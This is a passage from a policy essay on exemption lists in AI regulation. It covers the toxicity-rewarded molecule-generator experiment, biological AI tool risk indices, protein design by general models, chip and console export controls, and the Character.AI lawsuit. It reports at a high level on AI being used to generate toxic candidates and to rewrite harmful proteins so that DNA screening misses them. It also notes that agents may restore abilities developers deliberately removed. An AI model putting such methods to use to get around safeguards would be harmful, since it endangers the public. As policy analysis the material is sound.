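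The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some research in order to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to its preamble. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. A molecule generator that a drug company builds for its own chemists easily qualifies for the Article 2(6) exemption, but a general assistant that chemists use does not, because research isn't its sole purpose.

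The Act addresses weapons only in its rules for the largest general-purpose models. Companies that sign the European Commission's July 2025 code of practice must assess whether such models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Those duties normally begin at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A specialised chemistry model needs only a tiny fraction of that, so the assessment doesn't cover the software that chemists built for designing molecules.

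### A model rewarded for toxicity

Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. It holds a regular conference on how new science might affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Before the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins decided to test such misuse on a computer. They published the result in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons policy at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory.

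The company already had software that invented molecules and scored them with models that predicted their effects. Normally, a molecule lost points for predicted toxicity, but for the exercise the researchers rewarded it instead. In less than six hours, on one of the company's servers, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had set. Some were known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data. Many others were new, and the software predicted that some of these would be more toxic than the known agents.

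The researchers had spent decades using computers to look for medicines, and they wrote that misuse had never occurred to them. I think that is the most useful sentence in the paper for anyone who keeps an exemption list. They were experts who worked with toxicity predictions every day, but they had always thought of toxicity as something to remove. If asked in 2020 to name the dangers of their software, they would presumably have named a drug that failed or hurt a volunteer.

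The regulators' exemptions came after this experiment, so it did not make them out of date. The paper appeared in March 2022. The European Medicines Agency published its draft sixteen months later, the EU's legislators signed the AI Act in June 2024, and the FDA's notice came in January 2025. The working assumption of chemists, and of anyone who relied on it, had gone out of date. The regulators' texts left out a danger that was already public. The two medicines agencies left it out because weapons are not their job, and an official at either one would have had no power to act on a worry about nerve agents.

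The danger is that a drafter could copy the agencies' leniency into a law with a wider purpose. The same could happen with Colorado's "cybersecurity" entry.

### Whether the result justifies controls

Arguments for controlling drug-discovery AI often cite the Spiez exercise first. The exercise supports such controls only if the predicted poisons are in fact poisonous, someone can make them, they give an attacker something that known poisons don't, and controls on the software would prevent this. Each of these conditions is open to doubt.

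A model predicted the toxicity of the 40,000 molecules, but nobody made or tested them. Such models are least reliable for molecules unlike those they were trained on, as the new candidates would be. If only one in a thousand was as dangerous as predicted, the list would still contain 40 very dangerous molecules, but someone choosing from it at random would have to make and test about a thousand, on average, to find one. If one in ten was that dangerous, they would need to test about ten. Nobody knows the true proportion, and measuring it would require making the molecules.

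The software did rediscover known warfare agents that it had never been shown. I think this rules out the view that the list was mostly noise. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right about the new molecules, because the known agents belong to well-studied chemical families, and a model can do well on a familiar family while being badly wrong elsewhere.

Making the molecules is a separate difficulty from designing them. It requires ingredients, equipment and the skill to handle something that could kill the person making it. Urbina and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone could make their candidates, but they pointed out that many companies make molecules to order and that regulators supervise them lightly.

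Others think the practical obstacles are shrinking too. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that general AI models can already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. Harvard's Belfer Center regards lower barriers as the most immediate misuse risk, because language models and open biological tools can help people search the literature and troubleshoot their work. If they are right, weapons are a greater concern, but the case for controlling drug-discovery software is weaker, because the most important help would come from general assistants explaining laboratory work, which a licence for molecule generators would not cover.

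The third doubt is whether an attacker needs a new poison. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve agent that chemists had known since the 1930s. The cult had money and trained chemists but struggled to produce and deliver the agent. A group like that would gain little from 40,000 untested alternatives to a nerve agent that already works.

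Governments with laboratories are best placed to use new agents to get around lists of controlled chemicals. A new agent may be missing from the lists that customs officers and inspectors use, and doctors may not recognise its effects. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a type of nerve agent that was not on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the lists of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. The members added such agents in November 2019, the first time they had extended the schedules. Governments with such laboratories can also write their own software, so export controls would at most slow them down.

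The company's software resembled programs that anyone could download, and much of the data on toxicity was public, so a rule aimed at commercial products would have left similar programs in circulation. The researchers asked for milder measures. They wanted developers to offer sensitive models through an online service, where the owner can see and refuse requests. They also wanted ethics training for students and a way to report suspected misuse to the authorities.

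I think the exercise justifies removing drug discovery from any list of uses that are harmless *in general*, and restricting access to models that are good at predicting what is lethal to people. It doesn't justify requiring a licence for the whole field, because most discovery software does something else, such as finding a protein to target or predicting whether a pill will dissolve.

### Which biological tools are worrying

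RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have since built an index of AI tools for biology to find out how many deserve concern. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team found 1,131 tools in eight categories, including the design of small biological molecules. The team then assessed 57 of the most advanced tools for how useful they would be for misuse, how mature they were and how easily people could get them.

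RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that someone should look at them case by case. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The team chose the 57 because they were at the frontier, so the share of red tools among all 1,131 is probably much lower than a quarter, although nobody has assessed the rest.

Several of the red tools could, for example, predict which mutations would help a pandemic virus escape immunity. That is very different from looking for a better blood-pressure drug, although both might be called "drug discovery". In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a later RAND report, noted that many of the tools and data that drug companies produce are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily get them. She was more worried about open tools and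 data, including those from universities. She also thought that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

The figures on access support her worry. More than 60% of the red tools were open source, and once a developer has published a tool, nobody can recall it. Epoch AI looked at 375 biological AI models and found that only about 3% had any safeguards. This shows that most developers had not considered misuse, much like the chemists in the Spiez exercise. It doesn't measure danger, because some models, such as one that predicts how enzymes behave in laundry detergent, have little need for safeguards.

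Zakaria also explains why the usual ways of sorting AI models work badly here. Many biological tools need only modest computing power, and teams in 76 countries have built them. Rules based on training compute would miss most of these tools unless the limit were very low. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the limit to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even the lower limit would not have caught the software in the Spiez exercise, which was small and had been trained on chemicals, not DNA or proteins.

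Such an assessment can go out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the eighteen months before the team did its research. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that AI models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Later that year, researchers used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses can't infect people, so the Academies' judgement about human disease may well stand, but designing a whole working virus had seemed much further off. RAND now plans to replace its one-off index with an observatory that looks for new tools continuously and gives trusted governments the more detailed assessments.

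### Controlling instruments and chemicals instead

Governments can also control physical equipment instead of software. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put export controls on high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many features of single cells at once, and some mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight. Hospitals and drug companies use both for ordinary research. The department reasoned that these machines produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which could help a rival country train AI models for biology, and that these models could have military uses, including biological weapons.

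Flow cytometers became sensitive as a complement to AI, which had made their data more valuable. They are easier to control than models, because customs officers can find a machine in a crate but not a downloaded model. However, the controls affect every cancer laboratory that wants the same machine, even though a buyer would have to collect the data, train a model, design something with it and then make it before causing harm.

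Producing a designed molecule is closer to the harm than designing it, and several checks already apply at that stage. For proteins and viruses, many companies that manufacture DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. As Zakaria recounts, Microsoft researchers found that AI could rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that screening software no longer recognised them, which led to improved screening. The software had been comparing orders with a list of known dangers, and other lists could fail in the same way.

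The Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a chemical weapon is a better defence against new chemicals than its schedules, because it depends on purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted use, such as medicine or industry, and has types and quantities consistent with that use. A new poison designed by AI is therefore illegal as soon as somebody makes it for use as a weapon. The schedules still matter for inspection, because members have to declare the chemicals on them. A new agent that isn't listed can therefore escape routine inspection even though the ban covers it.

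The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, has begun to study how AI affects this arrangement. It held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024, and its scientific advisers then formed a temporary working group. The group covers benefits as well as threats, since the software that proposes new agents could also help inspectors recognise them and doctors find treatments. The OPCW has no power to license software, and its members would have to agree on any new duty.

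### General models that design proteins

All of this assumes that officials can tell which software is for drug discovery. That assumption was reasonable when designing a molecule required a specialised program and someone trained to run it.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes general-purpose models designing proteins through reasoning and ordinary computer code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to bind to five chosen targets, which is how many medicines work. The laboratory tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%, including at least one for every target, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised program, reported 19%.

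The 10.9% was the result of several models working together. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. A second experiment involved rewriting the sequences of existing proteins. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies), 128 (70%) bound their targets, and 179 of 272 redesigned antibody fragments (66%) kept their ability to bind. These rates are much higher, but the task was easier because the starting proteins already worked. On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while a newer internal OpenAI model beat it by 43.7% to 27.8%. Laboratory tests have yet to confirm that last result.

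Anthropic had got a similar result in August 2026 by another method. Vonk (2026) describes in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* how Anthropic's Claude models chose, installed and ran the open design programs that specialists use. The specialised software still designed the proteins, but no specialist had to operate it. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound, and Claude found working binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

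Neither experiment involved poisons, and sticking to a target is a much simpler property than being toxic, stable and easy to deliver. But they do show that the category no longer has a boundary, because someone can now get specialised protein design from a general model that does part of the work itself, or from one that runs free programs for the user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that AI agents may also imitate tools whose developers restrict access, or restore abilities that developers deliberately removed. There is already some evidence for such imitation. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an earlier OpenAI model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. The testers had switched off OpenAI's biological safety filters, so ordinary users would not get the same help with anything the filters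 recognise as hazardous.

An entry for "drug-discovery software" would now be wrong on either an exemption list or a control list. An exemption would cover a virus-design tool sold to vaccine makers, while a control would miss GPT-6, which nobody sells as drug-discovery software. Of the four forms of exemption, the one that names a use fails most clearly here, and the one based on intended purpose does little better.

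Medicines regulators treat discovery as the stage that needs least attention, but OpenAI restricts access to its discovery model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the specialised model in April 2026 and offered it only to approved organisations, citing the need for strong safeguards against biological misuse. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a later version, covers both the model's skill in medicinal chemistry and its biological and chemical risks. Yet at the April launch OpenAI also released a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. The access restriction applies to the specialised model, while much of the ability is spreading to the general models, which rely on filters to prevent misuse.

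### What over-control would cost

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is an example of the benefit at stake. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills people within three to five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients in China, on average, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The groups had fewer than twenty people each, so this was encouraging but far from proof. In September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well.

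If a licensing rule had delayed the design work by six months, every later stage would have come six months later, including any approval. For people with this disease, six months is a large part of the time they have left, but nobody would have counted them as victims of the rule. Rentosertib may still fail, as many drugs do in Phase 3, but such a rule would also delay drugs that succeed.

How much a control would have hindered drug discovery depends heavily on its form. A rule against rewarding toxicity in a molecule generator would not have affected rentosertib. A licence for all discovery software might have delayed it, as might an export ban by country, because Insilico works in both the United States and China. Restricting toxicity prediction itself would be the hardest case, because the predictor that was put to harmful use in the Spiez exercise also keeps harmful molecules away from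 volunteers. A university laboratory that lost access to good toxicity models would still design drugs but would know less about which ones were dangerous.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, proposes managed access as a compromise, in which developers would sort their tools by risk, offer different levels of access and check that users are legitimate. This suits a hazard that depends on who is using the tool, and it leaves most chemists free to work. But it can also delay or exclude legitimate users. OpenAI at first offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified business customers in the United States, and did not open it to eligible organisations worldwide until 11 September 2026, almost five months later. A good chemist at a small university in Kenya may not have the security policies and compliance staff that a large drug company can show a reviewer. Managed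 access also does not restrict tools that are already free to download.

A narrower exemption would solve most of the problem. Medicines regulators can keep regulating drug discovery lightly, because it poses little risk to patients. A law that also covers weapons could exempt discovery tools on the condition that nobody has altered them to seek out toxicity or to make a pathogen more dangerous, much as a US rule on weakened pathogens withdraws its exemption when someone restores their virulence. Honest companies would not have to do anything to comply. The condition would be hard to enforce against a person working alone on a private server, where the Spiez exercise took less than six hours, but it would give companies that host such tools a clear reason to refuse requests for these alterations.

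## Games: consoles, graphics chips and game-playing programs

Officials often cite video games as an example of harmless AI. The European Commission's public explanation of the AI Act lists AI-enabled video games as minimal-risk, alongside spam filters, though the Act itself doesn't mention them. Colorado's 2024 list exempted AI-enabled video games by name. Yet governments have restricted exports of a games console, a home computer and a graphics card made for gamers. "Games" can mean the machine people play on, the chip that draws the pictures or the program itself, and an exemption can be sound for one of these but badly wrong for another.

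### A limit that ordinary computers kept overtaking

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies agreed through CoCom, a committee in Paris, on what their companies could not sell to the Soviet bloc. They restricted computers mainly by speed. A very fast machine can simulate a nuclear explosion or help to design a stealth aircraft, and officials assumed that slower ones were for offices and universities. They later expressed the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which engineers calculate from a machine's design without running it.

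Johnston (1998) judges in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the controls on supercomputers worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. The machines were huge and rare and needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so a secret buyer could hardly have obtained one and kept it running. As late as 1991, a joint American and Russian study found that Russian factories could not yet match Intel's 386 processor, which was then in almost every American desktop.

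The controls became harder to maintain once cheap machines became fast. In the early 1990s the United States and Japan applied special safeguards to computers above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 ordinary American workstations, the powerful desktops that engineers use, exceeded that limit, and that autumn the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers by the risk that they would use computers for weapons. The hardest decisions concerned Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the limits rose after that.

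| Date of change | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1993 | 2,000, up from 195 | The US definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | Tier 3 countries |
| August 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers; 6,500 for military ones from January 2000 | Tier 3 countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3 countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tier 3 countries |
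| January 2002 | 190,000 | Tier 3 countries |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in a little over eight years, doubling about every ten months. Processors improved more slowly than that. Some of the rise came from the limit catching up with existing hardware, and some from counting processors in groups. A single Intel Itanium chip was rated at about 6,500 MTOPS, but a popular server design held 32 of them and was rated at about 190,000. By 2004 a typical new desktop reached 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer.

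The measure, MTOPS, also drew criticism. An American industry association complained in 1993 that people could turn mid-range workstations into supercomputers like "a Lego set". A study for the US Commerce and Defense Departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for control. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it with weighted teraflops in December 2005.

The hazard was still real. Russia reportedly evaded US licensing to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. A Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and went back to the United States in 1997. Weapon designers wanted fast computers, but officials had trouble defining what speed was dangerous.

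### How officials justified the higher limits

US law required the president to explain such increases to Congress, including whether foreign companies sold computers of the newly exempt speeds, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the increase to 190,000 MTOPS and found that officials had concentrated on foreign sales and assessed them incorrectly.

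The president's report predicted that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten companies that would make them. The auditors contacted all ten and found that by May only Unisys was producing one. Others planned to wait until 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because they saw little software and few buyers for such powerful machines. An industry coalition had asked for the increase. Commerce Department officials said they had done no formal study of foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally.

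The president's report contained little analysis of military uses. It argued that the computers would be of little value to countries without experience in using them for weapons, but this did not address China and Russia, the two countries with the most relevant experience. GAO's *Export Controls*, which covered the 1999 increase, had already found that the government had never clearly stated which security interests its limits protected. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the justification incomplete.

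The second criticism is more serious because nobody had written down what a weapon designer could do with 190,000 MTOPS but not with 85,000. A later official therefore could not tell whether the exemption was safe or the government had simply given up on enforcing anything lower. By contrast, if officials expect a product a year too early, they release it from controls a year too early, which does limited damage when foreign rivals will soon sell it anyway.

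The State Department replied that the limit no longer mattered much, because countries could link small computers together. A Defense Department analysis had concluded in October 2001 that linked computers were not equivalent to a single powerful one. On paper, 16 to 32 ordinary desktops from 2004 add up to 190,000 MTOPS. Whether they could do the same work as a single computer with that rating depends on the task, and some PlayStations later put this to a good test.

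### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

Apple released the Power Mac G4, a home and office computer, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie lists the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS, above the old limit of 2,000. Apple used this in an advertisement. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the narrator as saying that the US government had for the first time classified a personal computer as a weapon, and that Pentium PCs were "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still describes a ban covering 50 countries.

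The actual rule was less strict. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), published four weeks before the launch, allowed civilian buyers in Tier 3 to have computers of up to 12,300 MTOPS without a licence. The exporter had to notify the bureau first, and officials had ten days to object. Military buyers needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS.

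The bureau had already concluded that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely sold to control. It could not drop the notices at once, because Congress had required the president to report any such change and then wait about six months. President Clinton sent the report on 26 July 1999, and the higher limit took effect on 23 January 2000. For almost five months, exporters had to give notice of Tier 3 sales of a computer that the government considered uncontrollable. This was over-control, but the burden was small, and Apple used the restriction in its advertising.

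Japan's trade ministry restricted exports of the PlayStation 2, which Sony launched there in March 2000. According to *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000), the ministry first imposed restrictions because of the console's encryption, then added more in April because its parts could be adapted for weapons. In a Widescreen Review news report, an official dates the controls to March. The report says they covered even the eight-megabyte memory card.

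Sony's PlayStation 2 reportedly raised concerns about missile guidance because it processed images unusually quickly, and some missiles are steered by an operator who watches pictures from an onboard camera. Japanese exporters needed a licence to send abroad more than $472 worth of goods with military uses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*, a console cost $376, so anyone carrying two of them out of Japan needed government permission and risked up to five years in prison without it. Sony called the restrictions little more than extra paperwork. By 18 April, Japan's trade ministry had reclassified the console as a general-purpose product and was simplifying the procedure.

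The ministry was right that the console could process images fast, but it was much less realistic about controlling access. People in Japan had already bought 1.4 million of the machines, Sony was about to sell them in America and Europe, and its competitors were bringing out similar ones, so a government that wanted fast image processing for a missile would not have needed to smuggle a console out of Japan.

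### The Air Force's PlayStations

Ten years later, the US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, did build a supercomputer from consoles. It linked 1,716 PlayStation 3s to 84 conventional servers, each with two Nvidia graphics processors. The cluster, called Condor, could perform about 500 trillion operations a second. Graham (2010), in *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input*, reports that Condor cost $2 million, while its director put the cheapest comparable supercomputers at $50 million to $80 million.

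One of the Condor cluster's main jobs was surveillance. *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2013) describes software that turns radar signals into a new picture of a city-sized area every second. A PlayStation 3 had too little memory for a whole picture, so the engineers cut one test image into 12,408 small blocks and had the console's processors work on them separately. They also used less precise arithmetic wherever they could, because the console did it about ten times faster than more precise arithmetic.

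For this task, a console cost $380 and an Intel server cost $3,000. The console took about one and a half times as long, but it did the same amount of computing for a fifth of the price and a third of the electricity. Covering an area five kilometres across would have taken 1,664 consoles.

Condor supports the State Department's argument for work that splits into independent pieces, such as producing a radar image. It is much weaker evidence about simulations in which every processor constantly needs results from the others, and the Defense Department's caution about those may well have been right. The consoles were also the easy part of building Condor. At $380 each, they would have cost about $650,000, a third of the budget, and the laboratory still needed servers, fast network switches and engineers who could rewrite radar software for a games machine.

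An export limit could hardly have stopped a foreign laboratory from doing the same, because Sony sold tens of millions of PlayStation 3s and a buyer needed fewer than two thousand. Sony had more control, because it could change the console's software. Its April 2010 update removed the feature that let owners install another operating system, so anyone who accepted the update could no longer use the console in this way.

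### Why gaming cards became AI hardware

A game redraws the screen dozens of times a second, and each of the millions of pixels needs much the same arithmetic as its neighbours. Graphics chips therefore contain thousands of small processors that do the same operation at once. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and this work can be divided among many processors in the same way. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics cards for calculations unrelated to graphics.

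The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, later known as AlexNet, on two GTX 580 gaming cards in five to six days. In a contest where programs had five guesses at what a photograph showed, theirs was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The GTX 580 had been on sale for two years by then and had not changed, but researchers had found a new use for it.

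Nvidia later developed a separate line of chips for data centres, and in October 2022 the US government restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China. The rule combined a limit on processing speed with a limit on how fast chips could exchange data. Nvidia then designed versions for China that were slower only at exchanging data. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the renamed export bureau, concluded that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones, and it changed the rule's criteria in October 2023.

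### Separating gamers from data centres

The new rule used a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

The exporter calculates total processing performance (TPP) for each length of number the chip can handle and takes the highest result. A second figure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density test covers small modern chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that officials wanted to lower the limit on speed for data-centre chips, but that a lower limit alone would also have covered ordinary gaming chips. They therefore added a third test of whether the company has "designed or marketed" the chip for data centres.

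| Treatment | Chips for data centres | Other chips, such as gaming ones |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92 | None |
| Notice to the bureau 25 days before export to China and other arms-embargoed countries | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to 5.92 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
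| Exempt from these rules | Anything weaker | TPP below 4,800 |

Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, could do 330.3 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 5,285, just over the threshold. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Discloses US Ban On GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards Exports* reported that Nvidia had listed the card among the affected products. A week later the government brought part of the rule into force early, and Nvidia's next notice left the card out, so TechSpot published *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*. Both headlines were wrong, because the rule required exporters to give advance notice before sending the card to China and allowed officials to refuse the export. Sending it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Vietnam required neither notice nor permission.

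Nvidia solved its problem in December 2023 with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower card for China with a TPP of about 4,707. Its density of about 7.7 meant it would have needed a full licence if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres, but as a gaming card it was exempt. Nvidia did the same with the next generation. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, while the RTX 5090 D, at about 4,750, is again just below the threshold.

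The exemption depends partly on what the seller says the card is for, and buyers do not always use it that way. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming-card software to forbid use in data centres, presumably because some customers were already using the cards there. After the 2023 rule, technology sites published pictures of Chinese workshops taking RTX 4090s apart and remounting the chips on boards with coolers suited to servers. Some later versions had 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. The pictures show that people did this, but not how many.

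Gaming cards are poorly suited to training the largest models. They have less memory than data-centre chips and much slower connections to each other, so thousands of them working together would spend a lot of time waiting for data. They work quite well for running a finished model of moderate size or training a small one. The bureau said it wanted to restrict the training of large, advanced models, and the exemption looks reasonable for that purpose. It would be much harder to justify in a rule meant to keep AI out of drones or surveillance systems, which often run on small models.

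The bureau expected its limits to go out of date and asked companies how to refine them. The limits were out of date within two years, though for data-centre chips. By 2025 developers were getting better results from models by letting them compute for longer before answering, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20 was legal to sell to China because its TPP was low, but it had very fast memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speeds.

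In January 2026 the bureau relaxed its policy and began considering applications to sell China data-centre chips with a TPP of up to 21,000, subject to a limit on memory speed and other conditions. Such applications had previously faced a presumption of refusal. The chips had not become less capable, so the decision was about trade as well as risk. The change applied to licence applications and left the threshold for gaming cards at 4,800. If Nvidia's mid-priced cards pass that threshold in a generation or two, the bureau will face the problem its predecessor had with the Power Mac.

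### Programs that learned by playing

Encryption rules are even more lenient for games. Export controls cover many products that encrypt data, because spies and soldiers use encryption too. The Wassenaar states limit the main control to products whose primary function is security, communication, networking or computing, and US guidance lists games, games consoles and game development tools among the products that fall outside it. A game may encrypt a player's password or protect itself against copying, but that isn't its primary function. The exclusion now covers products like the PlayStation 2, which Japan initially restricted partly because of its encryption.

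The exclusion is still sound because the reason for it is still true. The same reasoning does not apply to the AI in games, because the methods that researchers developed there now have uses well beyond games. The most important is reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that developers also use on language models. Games suit this method because they have scores and a program can lose millions of times without doing any damage. DeepMind used it to beat top players at Go in 2016 and at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019.

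In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The program from Heron Systems, a small company, won and then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. The pilot flew in the same simulation using a virtual-reality headset.

The contest favoured the programs. They knew exactly where the opponent was, which no real sensor can guarantee, and the only weapons were guns. Heron's program won largely by flying straight at its opponent and shooting very accurately. Air Force training rules forbid such head-on attacks because the aircraft might collide. The score is weak evidence about real combat. DARPA's teams produced stronger evidence by putting such programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16, which flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. Safety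 pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not reveal who won.

In August 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich and Intel described Swift, a drone-racing system, in *Nature*. They trained it in a simulation to fly a small quadcopter through a course of seven gates as fast as possible. Then they flew the real drone, measured how its movements and its camera's estimates differed from the simulation, and trained Swift again with those errors included. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time. The drone carried its own camera and computer. The main training took 50 minutes on a workstation with an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card.

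But Swift was a specialist that knew the course in advance, and its developers warned that it could fail if the lighting changed. Four of its ten defeats came from hitting the other drone and four from hitting a gate. A military drone has to cope with places it has never seen and people trying to bring it down. Even so, the same method had worked in a simulation and then at racing speed in a real room, which many engineers had thought would be much harder.

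Newer agents learn from many games at once. In November 2025 DeepMind announced SIMA 2, which looks at the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It combines DeepMind's Gemini language model with training in a range of commercial games. Its predecessor had completed 31% of a set of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people, and SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's score. It could also carry out instructions in games and computer-generated worlds it had not trained on. DeepMind presented this as a step towards general-purpose robots, but all the tests were in virtual worlds, where mistakes do no physical damage.

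### Whether games became dual-use

Despite these cases, games themselves have mostly not become dual-use. Sony trained a racing program, Gran Turismo Sophy, with much the same kind of learning as Swift, and it beat some of the world's best players in 2021. Sony then released it as an opponent in a PlayStation game, where it drives only imaginary cars, so buying the game would not give a foreign army a military capability.

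If a government had responded to DeepMind's Go victory by requiring licences to export game-playing AI, the rule would not have affected the companies in DARPA's contest, which trained on a free flight simulator that is not a game, or the Zurich group, which used a simulation of its own drone. It would have burdened game studios while the method spread through published papers. A rule about the dangerous task, such as steering a weapon, would target the hazard much more closely, and the US control on map-analysis software takes roughly that form.

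Some games have uses beyond entertainment. The Czech studio behind the war game *Operation Flashpoint* helped turn its technology into Virtual Battlespace, which the US and other armies use to train soldiers, though it gives them nothing they could not get from an ordinary simulator. Recordings of gameplay may matter more. General Intuition, a company that grew out of a service for sharing gameplay clips, raised about $134 million in 2025 to train agents on such recordings, and it named search-and-rescue drones as an early use. If that works, people playing harmless games will have produced useful training data for drones, but requiring a licence to sell the games would not affect the recordings.

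### Character.AI and a different hazard

Character.AI is the clearest counterexample to the idea that entertainment is low-risk. It let people talk to invented characters and presented itself as entertainment, with a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. Many of its users were teenagers. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become deeply attached to one of the characters, died by suicide. His mother sued the company that October, and other families later sued too.

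The company argued that the conversations were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground and allowed claims that the app was a defective product. In November the company stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with several families. A settlement does not establish blame, and a single death can have many causes. But the company is unlikely to have restricted so many of its users if it still thought the risk to them was small.

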